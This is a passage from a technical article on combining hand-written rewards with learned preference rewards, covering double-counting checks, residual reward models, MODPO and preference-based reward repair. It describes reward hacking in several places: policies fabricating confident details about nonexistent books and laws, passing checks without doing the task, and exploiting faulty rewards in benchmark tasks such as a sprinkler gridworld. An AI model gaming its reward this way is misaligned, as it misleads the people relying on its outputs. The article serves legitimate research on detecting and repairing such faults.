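where $\Delta R$ is A's learned score minus B's and $\Delta x$ is the same difference in the component. (Here $b$ is a fitted coefficient, not the learned model's weight on $x$ as in the previous section.) Dividing through by $a$ shows that people's choices fit the reward $R + \frac{b}{a}x$, so $b/a$ is the weight still missing.

Suppose again that people value $x + q$. If the model has already learned $x + q$, the component explains nothing more, so $b/a = 0$ and adding any of $x$ counts it twice. If the model has learned $0.4x + q$, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$, so the developer should add $0.6x$. The table includes two more cases.

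| What the model learned | $a$ | $b$ | Weight to add, $b/a$ | Value of $x$ relative to $q$ if the designer adds $1 \cdot x$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x + q$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $0.4x + q$ | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| $0.8x + 2q$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| $1.6x + q$ | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 2.6 |

The third row is the second model with all its scores doubled, and it shows why $b$ alone is not enough. In the last row, the model already rewards $x$ too much, so the fitted weight is negative.

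Medical statisticians use nearly the same regression to update risk calculators. *Improving prediction models with new markers* (Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2016) extended a prostate cancer calculator with a new blood marker by fitting an intercept, one coefficient for the old score and one for the marker. The chance that the calculator ranked a random patient with cancer above one without rose from 0.69 to 0.74. In simulations with 100 patients, this method overfitted less than refitting every coefficient in the calculator. A regression on preference data normally needs no intercept, because swapping A and B should swap the probabilities. If labellers favour whichever response they see first, a term for display position accounts for this, as in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026).

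Earlier studies ran similar fits on human preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) predicted which summary people preferred using the system that wrote each one and the logarithm of the length ratio. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added differences in length and formatting to a Bradley–Terry ranking of chatbots, and length had the largest effect. It divided the length difference by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens count for more in a short answer. In the overlap check, $\Delta x$ should use the hand-written reward exactly as the training run will compute it; otherwise $b/a$ will be in the wrong units. With several hand-written rules, the same fit takes one coefficient per rule.

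The result is uninformative if labellers deliberately ignored $x$. If they judged only $q$ and the model learned only $q$, the fit gives $b/a = 0$, as it does for a model that has learned $x + q$. The designer should add $x$ at full weight to the first model and not add it to the second. The edited pairs can distinguish them, since breaking the code leaves the first model's score unchanged and lowers the second's by 1 point.

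The fit is also unreliable when $\Delta R$ and $\Delta x$ are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of $b$ is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and very different combinations of $a$ and $b$ can fit almost equally well. Revel and colleagues dropped features that the others predicted too well, but that doesn't work here because $x$ is the feature whose overlap is being checked. It is better to collect new labels on pairs that differ in $x$ but have similar learned scores. Refitting on random resamples of the comparisons shows how much $b/a$ varies.

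Noise in the learned score causes a subtler error. Suppose the model's score is $x + q$ plus random error with a quarter of the variance of $q$, and passing is unrelated to quality. Then $b/a$ is about 0.25 although nothing is missing, because the regression puts less weight on the noisy score and makes up the difference with $x$, which has no noise. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat drove both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, and controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead of the temperature. The regression showed a false link between ice cream and deaths in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. More data makes such false findings more likely, so a small $b/a$ is weak grounds for adding anything, even if it is statistically significant.

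### Comparing accuracy on held-out pairs

The last check before training measures how often each candidate reward ranks the preferred response higher: the learned model alone, the simple sum $R + wx$, and the refitted sum $aR + bx$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted on separate pairs. Rescaling a score doesn't change the ranking it gives, as *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* points out, so any gain of the refitted sum over the learned model comes from the added term.

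If the simple sum does worse than the learned model alone, the added weight is too large. But the simple sum can do better and still count a component twice. If the model has learned $0.4x + q$, adding $1 \cdot x$ gives passing a total weight of 1.4, which is closer than 0.4 to the correct weight of 1. Only the comparison with the refitted sum shows that an added weight of 0.6 would have been better.

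The differences in accuracy are likely to be small. Suppose the model has learned $x + q$, a third of pairs differ on the check, and the quality gap in those pairs is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. Adding $1 \cdot x$ then lowers overall accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points, and it would take around 1,600 pairs to distinguish this drop from chance. Looking only at the pairs that the learned and combined rewards rank differently is more efficient. In this example, people agree with the learned model on 61% of those pairs.

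### What to log during training

A curve of the total reward is nearly useless for spotting double counting, because the total rises with or without it. The developer should log the learned score and each hand-written component separately, before weighting, and keep the values for individual prompts. It also helps to log the learned score after subtracting the contribution of $x$, calculated from the weight measured with the edited pairs. In the running example, this leaves $q$. When the policy replaces response B with response A, $x$ and the total rise while $q$ and the learned score fall.

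Ordinary reward hacking shows a different pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while quality levels off. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* when they trained small language models against a learned reward and tracked quality with two stronger reward models. In one run, the share of the gain in learned reward that was not reflected in the stronger models' scores grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Policies trained against one of the reward models invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in at least 97% of test questions, because that model rewarded confident specifics.

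| Pattern | Learned score | Hand-written component | What people find in the responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double counting | Falls on prompts where passing costs quality | Rises | Responses really pass, but people prefer some of the failing ones |
| Hacking the learned model | Rises | Little change | Quality levels off or falls |
| Hacking the check | Little change, or falls | Rises | Responses pass without doing the task |

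The double-counting row comes from arithmetic, not an experiment. Averaged over all prompts, the learned score may well rise even with double counting, because many prompts involve no trade-off. Timing also helps distinguish a wrong weight from hacking. A wrong weight misranks pairs sampled from the starting policy, before any training, whereas hacking usually grows as the policy finds responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The edited pairs, unlike the logs, can rule out a hand-written weight that is simply too high.

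Wang, Zhang and colleagues also recommend logging the KL divergence from the starting policy and recomputing the covariances at checkpoints, because the behavior the reward encourages can change during training. A short trial run cannot safely replace a full one. When they ranked six modified reward models by how much unearned reward the policy collected, the order after about 25 steps had largely reversed by step 200.

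## Learning only the correction to the hand-written reward

A developer who measures the overlap after training then has to correct the combined reward. The developer can instead put the hand-written reward into the reward model before training starts, so that training on preferences only has to add what is missing. Cao and colleagues call this a residual reward model.

Write $h$ for the hand-written reward and $f$ for a neural network that learns the correction, or residual. The predicted chance that a person prefers A becomes

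$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\,[h(A) - h(B)] + [f(A) - f(B)]\,\big)$$

Training changes only $f$. The program computes the difference in hand-written reward and adds it inside the logistic function as a fixed offset. Reinforcement learning then uses the total, $h + f$, as its reward.

### Why the designer's weight drops out

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the gap in total reward equals the log-odds of people's choices. If a fraction $p$ of people choose A, the best residual therefore satisfies

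$$f(A) - f(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - [h(A) - h(B)]$$

Fitting subtracts from $f$ whatever the designer puts into $h$. In the running example, people value $x + q$, where $x$ is 1 if the response passes the check and $q$ is its quality. If $h = wx$, the residual that fits is $(1 - w)x + q$.

| Designer's weight $w$ | What the residual learns | Total with the residual | Total with simple addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
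| 0 | $x + q$ | $x + q$ | $x + q$ |
| 0.5 | $0.5x + q$ | $x + q$ | $1.5x + q$ |
| 1 | $q$ | $x + q$ | $2x + q$ |
| 3 | $-2x + q$ | $x + q$ | $4x + q$ |
| −1 | $2x + q$ | $x + q$ | $q$ |

Response B fails the check but is better written, and it scores 0.3 higher than A at every weight $w$. Under simple addition, A scores higher than B when $w$ exceeds 0.3.

Including the hand-written reward reduces the amount of data the network needs, even though its weight doesn't change the final total. At $w = 1$, the network only has to learn quality and doesn't have to predict whether code runs.

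Matching the preferences is only desirable if they cover everything that matters. Suppose the labellers followed an instruction to ignore the check and judge $q$ alone. Adding $x$ afterwards would then be correct, apart from any weight the model already gives $x$ as a stand-in for quality. The residual method would instead learn $q - wx$, so the check would have no effect on the total. The fit also removes deliberate emphasis. If a company wants a failed security check to count double and writes that into $h$, the fit will restore the weight its labellers gave the check. The company has to add the extra weight after the fit.

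Labelling mistakes affect the total reward too. If labellers choose the wrong response 10% of the time, a pair for which they all prefer the same response will show only a 90% majority. Fitting then pulls the gap in total reward towards $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, even if the whole gap comes from something a program measured exactly.

### The algorithm step by step

Cao and colleagues built their version on PEBBLE, the preference-learning method they also used as a baseline. The policy learns through soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on stored experience as well as new experience. The steps are:

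1. Start with an untrained policy, an untrained residual network, and empty stores for experience and preferences.
2. Let the robot act. At each time step, compute $h$, add the current residual, and store the step together with both $h$ and the total.
3. Every 5,000 steps, draw 50 pairs of clips from the stored experience, each clip 50 steps long. Ask the labeller which clip in each pair is better and keep the answers.
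4. Train the residual on the stored answers, using the loss with the offset.
5. Recompute the total reward of every stored step with the updated residual.
6. Keep updating the policy on the stored experience, and continue from step 2.

Step 5, relabelling, is easy to forget. The policy may train on experience from hundreds of thousands of steps ago, and the totals stored with that experience were computed with older residuals. The oldest totals used a residual that had not been trained on any comparisons, so without relabelling the policy would keep learning from totals in which the hand-written reward was uncorrected. Storing $h$ separately means only the residual has to be recomputed.

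The residual network also receives the value of $h$ as an input, next to the state $s$ and action $a$:

$$\hat r(s,a) = h(s,a) + f\big(s,\, a,\, h(s,a)\big)$$

Giving the residual network $h$ as an input makes the hand-written reward easier to cancel. If the check has a weight of 3, the correct residual contains $-2x$, which the network can produce by subtracting two thirds of $h$. With only the text of the response, it would first have to predict whether the code passes, and each mistake would leave part of the excess weight in place.

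### A penalty from a Gaussian prior

Many different residuals can fit a limited set of comparisons equally well. Bayes' rule gives a reason to prefer a small one, and Cao and colleagues use it to motivate their method. Suppose that, before anyone collects preferences, the designer believes the true reward $r_i$ at each state and action $i$ is normally distributed around the hand-written reward $h_i$ with standard deviation $\tau$:

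$$p(r) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_i (r_i - h_i)^2\right)$$

After observing comparisons $D$, the probability of a reward function is proportional to $p(D \mid r)\,p(r)$. Taking the negative logarithm and writing $r = h + f$ gives

$$-\log p(r \mid D) = L(h + f) + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_i f_i^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss summed over the comparisons. The most probable reward is the one that minimises this expression. It balances fitting the preferences against a penalty on the squared residual, and a designer who trusts the formula more chooses a smaller $\tau$. (One line of the derivation in the paper's appendix has a sign slip. The penalty adds to the loss, as here.)

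A soft penalty slows the correction, but enough data overcomes it. For example, let the check have a weight of 3 and let $\tau = 1$. With no data, A leads B by 3. If three people choose A and four choose B, the best fit cuts A's lead to 0.45. After 100 comparisons, with 43 for A and 57 for B, B leads by 0.22, close to the 0.28 that those choices imply.

The published algorithm omits the penalty term and trains only on the cross-entropy loss. It keeps the residual small with a hard limit, which applies regardless of the amount of data.

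### When the limit blocks the repair

The residual network ends with a tanh function, which keeps its output between −1 and 1. If each response receives a single score, the residual can change the gap between two responses' scores by at most 2, by giving one response −1 and the other +1.

With a weight of 3 on the check, the hand-written reward gives A 3 points and B none. People put B ahead by 0.3, so the residual has to raise B by 3.3 relative to A. It can raise B by only 2, so A still scores 1 point higher. The model therefore predicts that 73% of people prefer A, but only 43% do. For this pair, the residual can fully correct a weight of up to 1.7.

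A weight of 1 can also make the check count for too much if quality varies a lot. The residual then has to reproduce $q$, but it cannot separate two responses by more than 2 units, however much they differ. Large differences in quality therefore shrink, while the check keeps its full weight.

In the robot experiments the limit applies to each time step, so over a 50-step clip the residual can shift the gap by up to 100. But the hand-written reward also adds up over those steps, so the limit still matters if $h$ misjudges the difference between two states by more than 2. This rarely happens when $h$ measures distance in metres. If it uses centimetres, being 0.3 metres further from the goal lowers the reward by 30 points per step, and the residual could cancel only 2 of those points if people did not care about the difference.

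Rescaling the hand-written reward first reduces this problem, but the paper gives two different formulas for it. The main text subtracts the average of $h$ and divides by its standard deviation. Appendix B.3 subtracts nothing, and divides only when the standard deviation $\hat\sigma_h$ is above 1:

$$N(h) = \frac{h}{\max(1, \hat\sigma_h)}$$

The subtraction cancels out when comparing clips of equal length, but the division can change the scale of the hand-written reward. A distance reward with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes ten times larger under the main text's formula and stays the same under the appendix's. According to the appendix, its formula changed nothing in the reported experiments because those hand-written rewards were already on a suitable scale. Someone reimplementing the method should state which formula they used, since the two give the hand-written reward different strengths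 wherever the residual does not fully correct it.

Neither formula guarantees that the residual can make the repair. The table applies both to the check with its weight of 3.

| Share of responses that pass | Formula | A's lead from the check after rescaling | Correction needed | Outcome with a correction of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Either | 2 | 2.3 | A and B tie |
| 10% | Main text | 3.3 | 3.6 | A wins by 1.3 |
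| 10% | Appendix | 3 | 3.3 | A wins by 1 |

When few responses pass, the standard deviation of $h$ is small, but passing still has its full effect on pairs that include a passing response. It is safer to drop the tanh and use the squared penalty, or to widen the range until it covers the largest correction needed to fit the labelled pairs.

### Learning a scale for the hand-written reward

Cao and colleagues always add $h$ with a coefficient of 1. A developer could instead learn a coefficient $\alpha$ from the same comparisons:

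$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\,\alpha\,[h(A) - h(B)] + [f(A) - f(B)]\,\big)$$

In the example with a weight of 3, $\alpha = 1/3$ restores the check's proper weight. The residual then only has to supply the 1.3 difference in quality between A and B, which is within the limit.

Because $\alpha$ is a single number, relatively few comparisons are enough to estimate it, and the correction also applies to prompts that nobody has labelled. Using a single number is a drawback if the right weight varies between prompts. For example, passing a check may matter a lot in production code and hardly at all in a rough sketch, so one coefficient is a compromise that $f$ then has to adjust.

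If nothing limits the residual, the data do not determine $\alpha$. A coefficient of 1 with a residual of $q - 2x$ gives the same total as a coefficient of 1/3 with a residual of $q$. Both fit the labelled pairs equally well, but they can behave differently on new responses if the network's estimate of $-2x$ is poor there. A penalty on the squared residual favours the second solution, so it makes sense to combine the penalty with a learned coefficient. With several hand-written components, each would need its own coefficient, because a single one would scale them all by the same factor.

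### Where there are no comparisons

The derivation above holds for pairs that people have compared. Elsewhere, the total is $h$ plus whatever the network extrapolates, and a strong penalty keeps this total close to $h$. For example, if the labelled pairs include no database queries that fail the check, they contain no direct evidence that a weight of 3 is too high for database queries. The residual may carry over what it learned from other code, or it may leave the weight at 3. Accuracy on held-out pairs will not reveal the problem if those pairs also lack failing queries.

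The robot algorithm reduces this risk by drawing new clips as the policy changes. If an excessive weight makes the arm behave badly, labellers soon see clips of it. But the clips only show behaviour that the current reward encourages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found the method weak on tasks built around reward hacking, because the comparisons covered only the states the policy had reached under the hand-written reward. Language model developers who collect all their comparisons before reinforcement learning get no new evidence even about the outputs the policy goes on to produce.

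### What the experiments compared

The revised version of the paper covers eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs (seeds) per task. In four of them, a robot arm with access to exact positions must press a button, sweep a puck into a hole, open a door, or unlock a door. Two more tasks repeat two of these with camera images as input, and the last two are walking tasks. A script labeled the comparisons using each task's true reward, which the learning algorithm never received.

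In an earlier version of the paper, PEBBLE had a success rate of 64.4%, averaged over training and across five arm tasks. The residual method with the full distance reward raised this to 77.8%, and a policy trained on the true reward reached 89.0%. Most of the improvement came from the part of the distance reward that guides the gripper to the object, because the arm has to reach the object before it can move it. That part gave 76.3% by itself, compared with 69.9% for the part that measures the object's distance from its target.

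The advantage also grew when comparisons were scarce. In the earlier version's tests on the button task, PEBBLE's final success rate fell below 60% when the researchers cut each batch from 50 comparisons to 10 or collected a batch only every 20,000 steps. The residual method stayed at or above 90% with either the full distance reward or the gripper part.

On the door-unlocking task, policies trained on the hand-written rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time. Adding the residual learned from preferences raised this to 100%. With camera images, the hand-written reward could not use the object's current position, and policies trained on it alone stayed near 0% success, while the residual method solved both tasks.

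Fine-tuning is another way to use an existing reward. The researchers trained a reward network on demonstrations for 400,000 steps, then switched it to the preference loss. Its gradients fell to almost zero at the switch, so the network nearly stopped learning. The residual method avoids this by leaving the existing reward unchanged and training a separate network on a single loss.

#### Useless and misleading hand-written rewards

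To test how much the method depends on a sensible $h$, Cao and colleagues replaced it with zero, with random values, and with the negated distance reward. With zero, the method reduces to ordinary preference learning. It did slightly worse than PEBBLE, which starts with an exploration period that the residual method skips. The extra input is also useful when $h$ is random, because a network that did not receive the random values could not predict them from the state and so could not subtract them.

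The negated reward rewards the arm for moving away from the object. Even so, the total reward ranked almost all pairs correctly within 50,000 steps on one task, and the residual soon outweighed the hand-written part. On door unlocking, the policy eventually succeeded but learned more slowly than PEBBLE. This test comes close to the tanh limit, because the residual can differ by at most 2 between two states, and it must differ by that much to restore the original reward when the negated reward differs by 1. A policy can still succeed with a smaller correction, since the total reward only has to favour the right actions, not match the true reward exactly.

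The researchers also asked GPT-5 to write reward functions from each task's source code. For a two-legged walker, it produced a weighted sum with up to 1 point for moving at the target speed, 0.5 for being upright and 0.5 for standing at the right height. A robot that stands still gets half the maximum. The task's true reward multiplies posture by a speed term, so the same robot gets a sixth of the maximum. The residual therefore has to cancel some of the credit for standing still first. Training was slower with this reward than with a simple penalty for leaning over, but on the arm tasks GPT-5's rewards were the best of the three kinds tested.

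#### Wrong labels, human labels and a real robot

When the researchers flipped 10% of the script's answers on the button task, the residual method succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 16.0% for MRN, another method that learns a reward from preferences. The residual method did much worse in the earlier version of the paper, where wrong labels hurt it considerably and it improved only slightly on PEBBLE. The newer comparison is with MRN rather than PEBBLE, so the large gap does not measure how much the residual adds to PEBBLE.

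Human labels were a small part of the work. Five volunteers compared clips in a window-opening experiment with a budget of 400 comparisons. Their screen showed each clip's total true reward as a tiebreaker, so their labels depended more on the formula than ordinary human preferences would. But when a high-scoring clip looked clumsy, most of the volunteers chose the other one.

The team trained policies in simulation with scripted preferences, then tested them on a real Franka Panda arm without further training. The earlier version reports three seeds with 20 trials each. After 800,000 training steps, the residual method pushed a cube successfully in 95% of trials, compared with 90% for PEBBLE. It picked up a cube and carried it to a target in 95% of trials, while PEBBLE never succeeded. The revised version uses five seeds.

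#### The missing comparison with simple addition

These experiments compare the residual method with preferences alone, the hand-written reward alone and fine-tuning, but not with simple addition. The results are good evidence that combining preferences with the hand-written reward works better than using either one alone, but Jian and colleagues found the same with simple addition. The argument that an offset is better than a sum therefore still depends on the derivation.

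The experiment with the negated reward comes closest to testing the derivation. A separately trained model would have been added to that reward at whatever relative size the two had, whereas the residual could learn to cancel it. But Cao and colleagues did not run that comparison. A direct test would give both methods the same hand-written reward, preference comparisons and seeds, and would vary the designer's weight. If the derivation holds in practice, the policies trained with simple addition should drift further from people's preferences as the weight grows, and those trained with the residual should hardly change until they reach the limit.

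### The same offset in direct preference optimisation

Many developers of language models skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons directly. DPO uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty in reverse. If a policy $\pi$ is the best one for some reward, that reward must equal

$$\rho(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

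plus a term that is the same for every response $y$ to the prompt. DPO puts $\rho$ in the place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy until it fits.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended this to several rewards under the name MODPO. With one preference dataset and one other reward $h$, both at a weight of 1, their model is

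$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\,[\rho(A) - \rho(B)] - [h(A) - h(B)]\,\big)$$

MODPO resembles the residual method, except that its offset has a minus sign, which reverses the offset's effect. To match people's choices, $\rho(A) - \rho(B)$ must equal the log-odds plus the difference in hand-written reward. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any $h$, the resulting policy is the best one for the sum of the preference reward and $h$. MODPO therefore does simple addition in a single training run, so it counts the check twice if the preferences already include it.

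The next table shows all three possibilities for the check with a weight of 1, when $\beta = 0.5$ and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability.

| Offset in the loss | What the policy optimises | A's lead over B | Probability of A when choosing between A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $-[h(A) - h(B)]$, as in MODPO | $2x + q$ | 0.7 | 80% |
| None, as in plain DPO | $x + q$ | −0.3 | 35% |
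| $+[h(A) - h(B)]$ | $q$ | −1.3 | 7% |

Applying the residual method directly to DPO means adding $h$ to the policy's implicit reward during training. The policy then learns only the correction, so the developer has to apply $h$ when generating text, for instance by sampling several responses and reweighting each by $e^{h/\beta}$. If the preference data already reflect what the hand-written check measures, plain DPO avoids the double count with less effort.

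MODPO's sum is the right target when the rewards are separate. Zhou and colleagues ran one experiment on data in which labellers had judged helpfulness and harmlessness independently. In another, which used answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, the rewards probably overlapped. The preferences were about overall quality, and the team combined them, one at a time, with scores for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, which people presumably considered when they judged quality.

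The combined reward in that experiment was $(1 - \lambda)h + \lambda r$, where $r$ is the preference reward and $\lambda$ took the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. If $r$ fully includes the component, as in $x + q$ with $h = x$, this works out as

$$(1 - \lambda)x + \lambda(x + q) = x + \lambda q$$

Changing $\lambda$ changes how much quality counts but not the weight on $x$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the component counts ten times as much relative to quality as people think it should. Only $\lambda = 1$ reproduces their preferences. Zhou and colleagues did notice one overlap, between factual accuracy and completeness. Copying passages from the source improves both, so they dropped completeness from a test with three objectives.

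On these question-answering tasks, MODPO consistently gave better trade-offs than reinforcement learning on the same weighted sums, and it used 9.4 GPU hours per model instead of 34. The evaluation used the learned reward models rather than human judges. The comparison is evidence that MODPO optimises a chosen sum efficiently, but it does not test whether that sum counts relevance twice.

Later methods use offsets for other purposes. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) makes the required gap larger when one response is much better than the other. The offset is a constant $\alpha$ times an increasing function of the difference between the responses' scores, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). If that function leaves the difference unchanged and the scores match people's preferences exactly, the policy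 optimises $1 + \alpha$ times the preference reward. This has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty and does not change the balance between the check and quality. If the score is only the check, the method becomes MODPO and adds $\alpha x$ to the preference reward.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a general form for such losses, in which the preferred response must lead by a target margin. That form includes the minus sign, so a developer who uses a hand-written score as the margin should expect it to add weight. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) augment DPO with objectives the designer chooses, such as simpler language, which they note may not agree with what users prefer. The designer may well want the extra weight when they disagree, but if users already prefer simpler language, the objective can count that preference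 twice.

### Treating the two rewards as competing objectives

The residual method assumes one true reward, which the preferences reveal and the hand-written reward approximates. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the hand-written baseline and people's preferences as separate objectives. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on the other. They first train a policy on the baseline, then ask people to compare pairs of its trajectories and train a reward model on the answers. They used preferences from a user study to train a policy for a robot that moves among people.

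*Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) describes the result as a smooth interpolation between the preferences and the baseline objectives. Marta and colleagues let whoever picks a policy from that range decide how much weight each gets. In the residual method, by contrast, preferences override the hand-written reward wherever there are enough of them.

Their approach suits a baseline that measures something the labellers cannot judge. Bystanders can tell whether a robot passes uncomfortably close but not how much a detour wears down its battery, so a residual fitted to their choices would tend to cancel a penalty for battery wear. But if both objectives include reaching the destination and the operator interpolates between them with a weighted sum, the formula $x + \lambda q$ applies here too. Moving halfway towards the preferences would leave the destination's weight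 unchanged and give everything else people care about half the weight they intended.

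## Directing the correction to where the hand-written reward is wrong

Preferences determine only the difference in total reward between two trajectories, where a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a task. If the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, a residual can raise the total for the preferred trajectory, lower it for the rejected one, or do both. These corrections fit the labelled pair equally well, but they can lead to different policies because a policy can also produce behaviour that nobody has compared.

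Suppose a robot's task is to water tomatoes, and each one it waters is worth 1 point. Its hand-written reward also gives points for standing at a sprinkler, where the tomatoes look watered but aren't. Trajectory S goes to the sprinkler and scores 5, though it is really worth 1. Trajectory R waters three tomatoes and scores 3. Trajectory T waters four and scores 4, but nobody has compared it with anything. R is really 2 points better than S, so under the Bradley–Terry model 88% of people prefer it. The hand-written reward scores R 2 points lower than S, so the correction has to raise R by 4 points relative to S.

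| Repair | Change to S | Change to R | New totals for S, R and T | Highest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower S | −4 | 0 | 1, 3, 4 | T |
| Split the change | −2 | +2 | 3, 5, 4 | R |
| Raise R | 0 | +4 | 5, 7, 4 | R |

If the correction doesn't affect T, only the first repair leads the next policy to the best of the three. Minimising the squared penalty from the Gaussian prior in the previous section would select the split instead, because the penalty is 8 for the split and 16 for either one-sided repair.

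Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) for this situation. Like the residual method, it adds a learned correction $f$ to a fixed hand-written reward $h$. It differs in how it chooses trajectories to compare and in its loss, which penalizes raising the reward more than lowering it.

### The three-term loss

For each pair, let $\tau_w$ be the trajectory that people preferred and $\tau_l$ the one they rejected. Write $h(\tau)$ and $f(\tau)$ for the discounted sums of the hand-written reward and the correction over a trajectory. PBRR minimises

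$$-\sum_{\text{all pairs}} \log \sigma\big([h(\tau_w) + f(\tau_w)] - [h(\tau_l) + f(\tau_l)]\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{n_+} \sum_{\text{ranked correctly}} \big[f(\tau_w)^2 + f(\tau_l)^2\big] \;+\; \frac{\lambda_2}{n_-} \sum_{\text{ranked wrongly}} f(\tau_w)^2$$

The first term is the usual preference loss with an offset. (The published formula omits the minus sign, but without it training would push the total reward away from the preferences.) The second term covers the $n_+$ pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks as people do, and keeps the correction near zero on both trajectories. The third covers the $n_-$ pairs that it ranks wrongly. This term penalizes only changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the correction can lower the rejected trajectory's reward without penalty. Before weighting, the penalty is 0, 4 and 16 for the three repairs in the table.

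The original hand-written reward decides which pairs count as correctly ranked, so a pair stays in the same group as the correction improves.

The penalties have to shrink, or the correction could never raise the reward of a trajectory that deserves more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to $10/n_+$, which is 0.1 once the hand-written reward has ranked 100 pairs correctly. The first term grows with every new pair, so the penalties matter mostly in the early rounds. Oddly, they shrink most slowly when the hand-written reward gets most pairs wrong.

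The penalties apply to a trajectory's total correction, so changes of +5 at one step and −5 at another are not penalized if discounting weights the two steps about equally. Noisy labels also put some comparisons in the wrong group. In the example, the 12% of people who prefer S to R agree with the hand-written reward, so their comparisons count as correctly ranked, and the second term pulls the correction to S back towards zero.

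That second term is a drawback when the problem is an excessive weight. The check from earlier sections has a hand-written weight of 3, but people value it at 1. If a passing and a failing response are equally well written, the hand-written reward ranks them correctly but separates them by 3 points instead of the 1 that people's choices imply. The penalty discourages correcting this pair, so the check keeps some of its excess weight until the penalty fades. Only pairs that the extra weight reverses, such as responses A and B, can be corrected downward with little or no penalty. PBRR therefore suits a reward that is badly wrong in a few places better than one that gives a common component somewhat too much weight everywhere.

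### Comparing with a reference policy

A loss can only correct an exploit that shows up in the comparisons. PBRR looks for exploits by comparing the current policy with a reference policy, such as one that a designer built from simple rules or a few demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on $h + f$. In the first round $f$ is zero.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy $k$ times each, and ask which trajectory is better in each of the $k^2$ possible pairs.
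3. Add the answers to those from earlier rounds.
4. Reset the correction network and train it on all the answers with the three-term loss.

The tomato task is an example of what can go wrong when the comparisons come from elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the residual method's first policy headed for the sprinkler, as did the trajectories in its comparisons. If both trajectories in a pair collect the sprinkler's undeserved reward, most of it cancels in the difference between their total rewards, so the preferences can't be used to tell that it is undeserved. The trajectories differed in how many tomatoes they passed on the way, and the correction raised the reward for those squares. The next policy stayed in the same part of the grid and left the tomatoes in the top half unexplored.

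Comparing the sprinkler policy with a reference policy that waters a few tomatoes immediately exposes the exploit. But good comparisons aren't enough with the ordinary loss. When the researchers removed the two penalties, the correction raised the reward for the three tomatoes the reference policy visits, and the new policy went there and ignored the tomatoes on the right. Raising the reward this way is the "raise R" repair from the table.

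In a constructed example with $n$ options, the hand-written reward overrates one option but ranks the best option second. PBRR needs a single comparison to find the best option, while comparing random pairs takes $n/2$ comparisons on average before one includes the overrated option. PBRR's speed depends on the hand-written reward ranking the best option second. Suppose there is also a trajectory U whose true reward is 6 but whose hand-written reward is 2. After PBRR lowers the reward for S, the policy follows T, and people prefer T to R, as the hand-written reward predicts. PBRR therefore makes no further correction, and the policy never tries U. The paper includes an example of this kind, in which PBRR finds a policy that is better than the reference policy but not the best one.

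The reference policy doesn't have to be good. Replacing it with a randomly initialised one left PBRR's results largely unchanged, which the researchers attribute to the random policy visiting states and actions that the trained policy does not. When half of each batch consisted of comparisons between the current policy's own trajectories, PBRR did worse in the early rounds on two tasks and declined in later rounds on a third, but on the pandemic task it eventually did better than with the standard batches.

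### Results on four tasks

The main experiments use four simulated tasks from an existing reward-hacking benchmark.

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | What the policy does | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
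| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Tomato gridworld | Pays for standing at the sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

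A program supplied all the labels, sampling them from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. It compared whole episodes, except in the insulin task, where the researchers split each episode of 5,760 steps into three to save memory. They avoided short clips because, as Knox and colleagues had argued, total reward is a poor model of how people judge short clips. However, a preference between two whole episodes gives little information about which step was at fault.

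One baseline trained a policy on the hand-written reward alone, with a penalty for departing from the reference policy's behaviour. The researchers chose the best form of this penalty using the true reward, which no real designer would have. Two other baselines learned a reward from preferences alone, one with the same kind of penalty. The residual method was also tested with and without the penalty. A policy trained on the true reward showed what was achievable.

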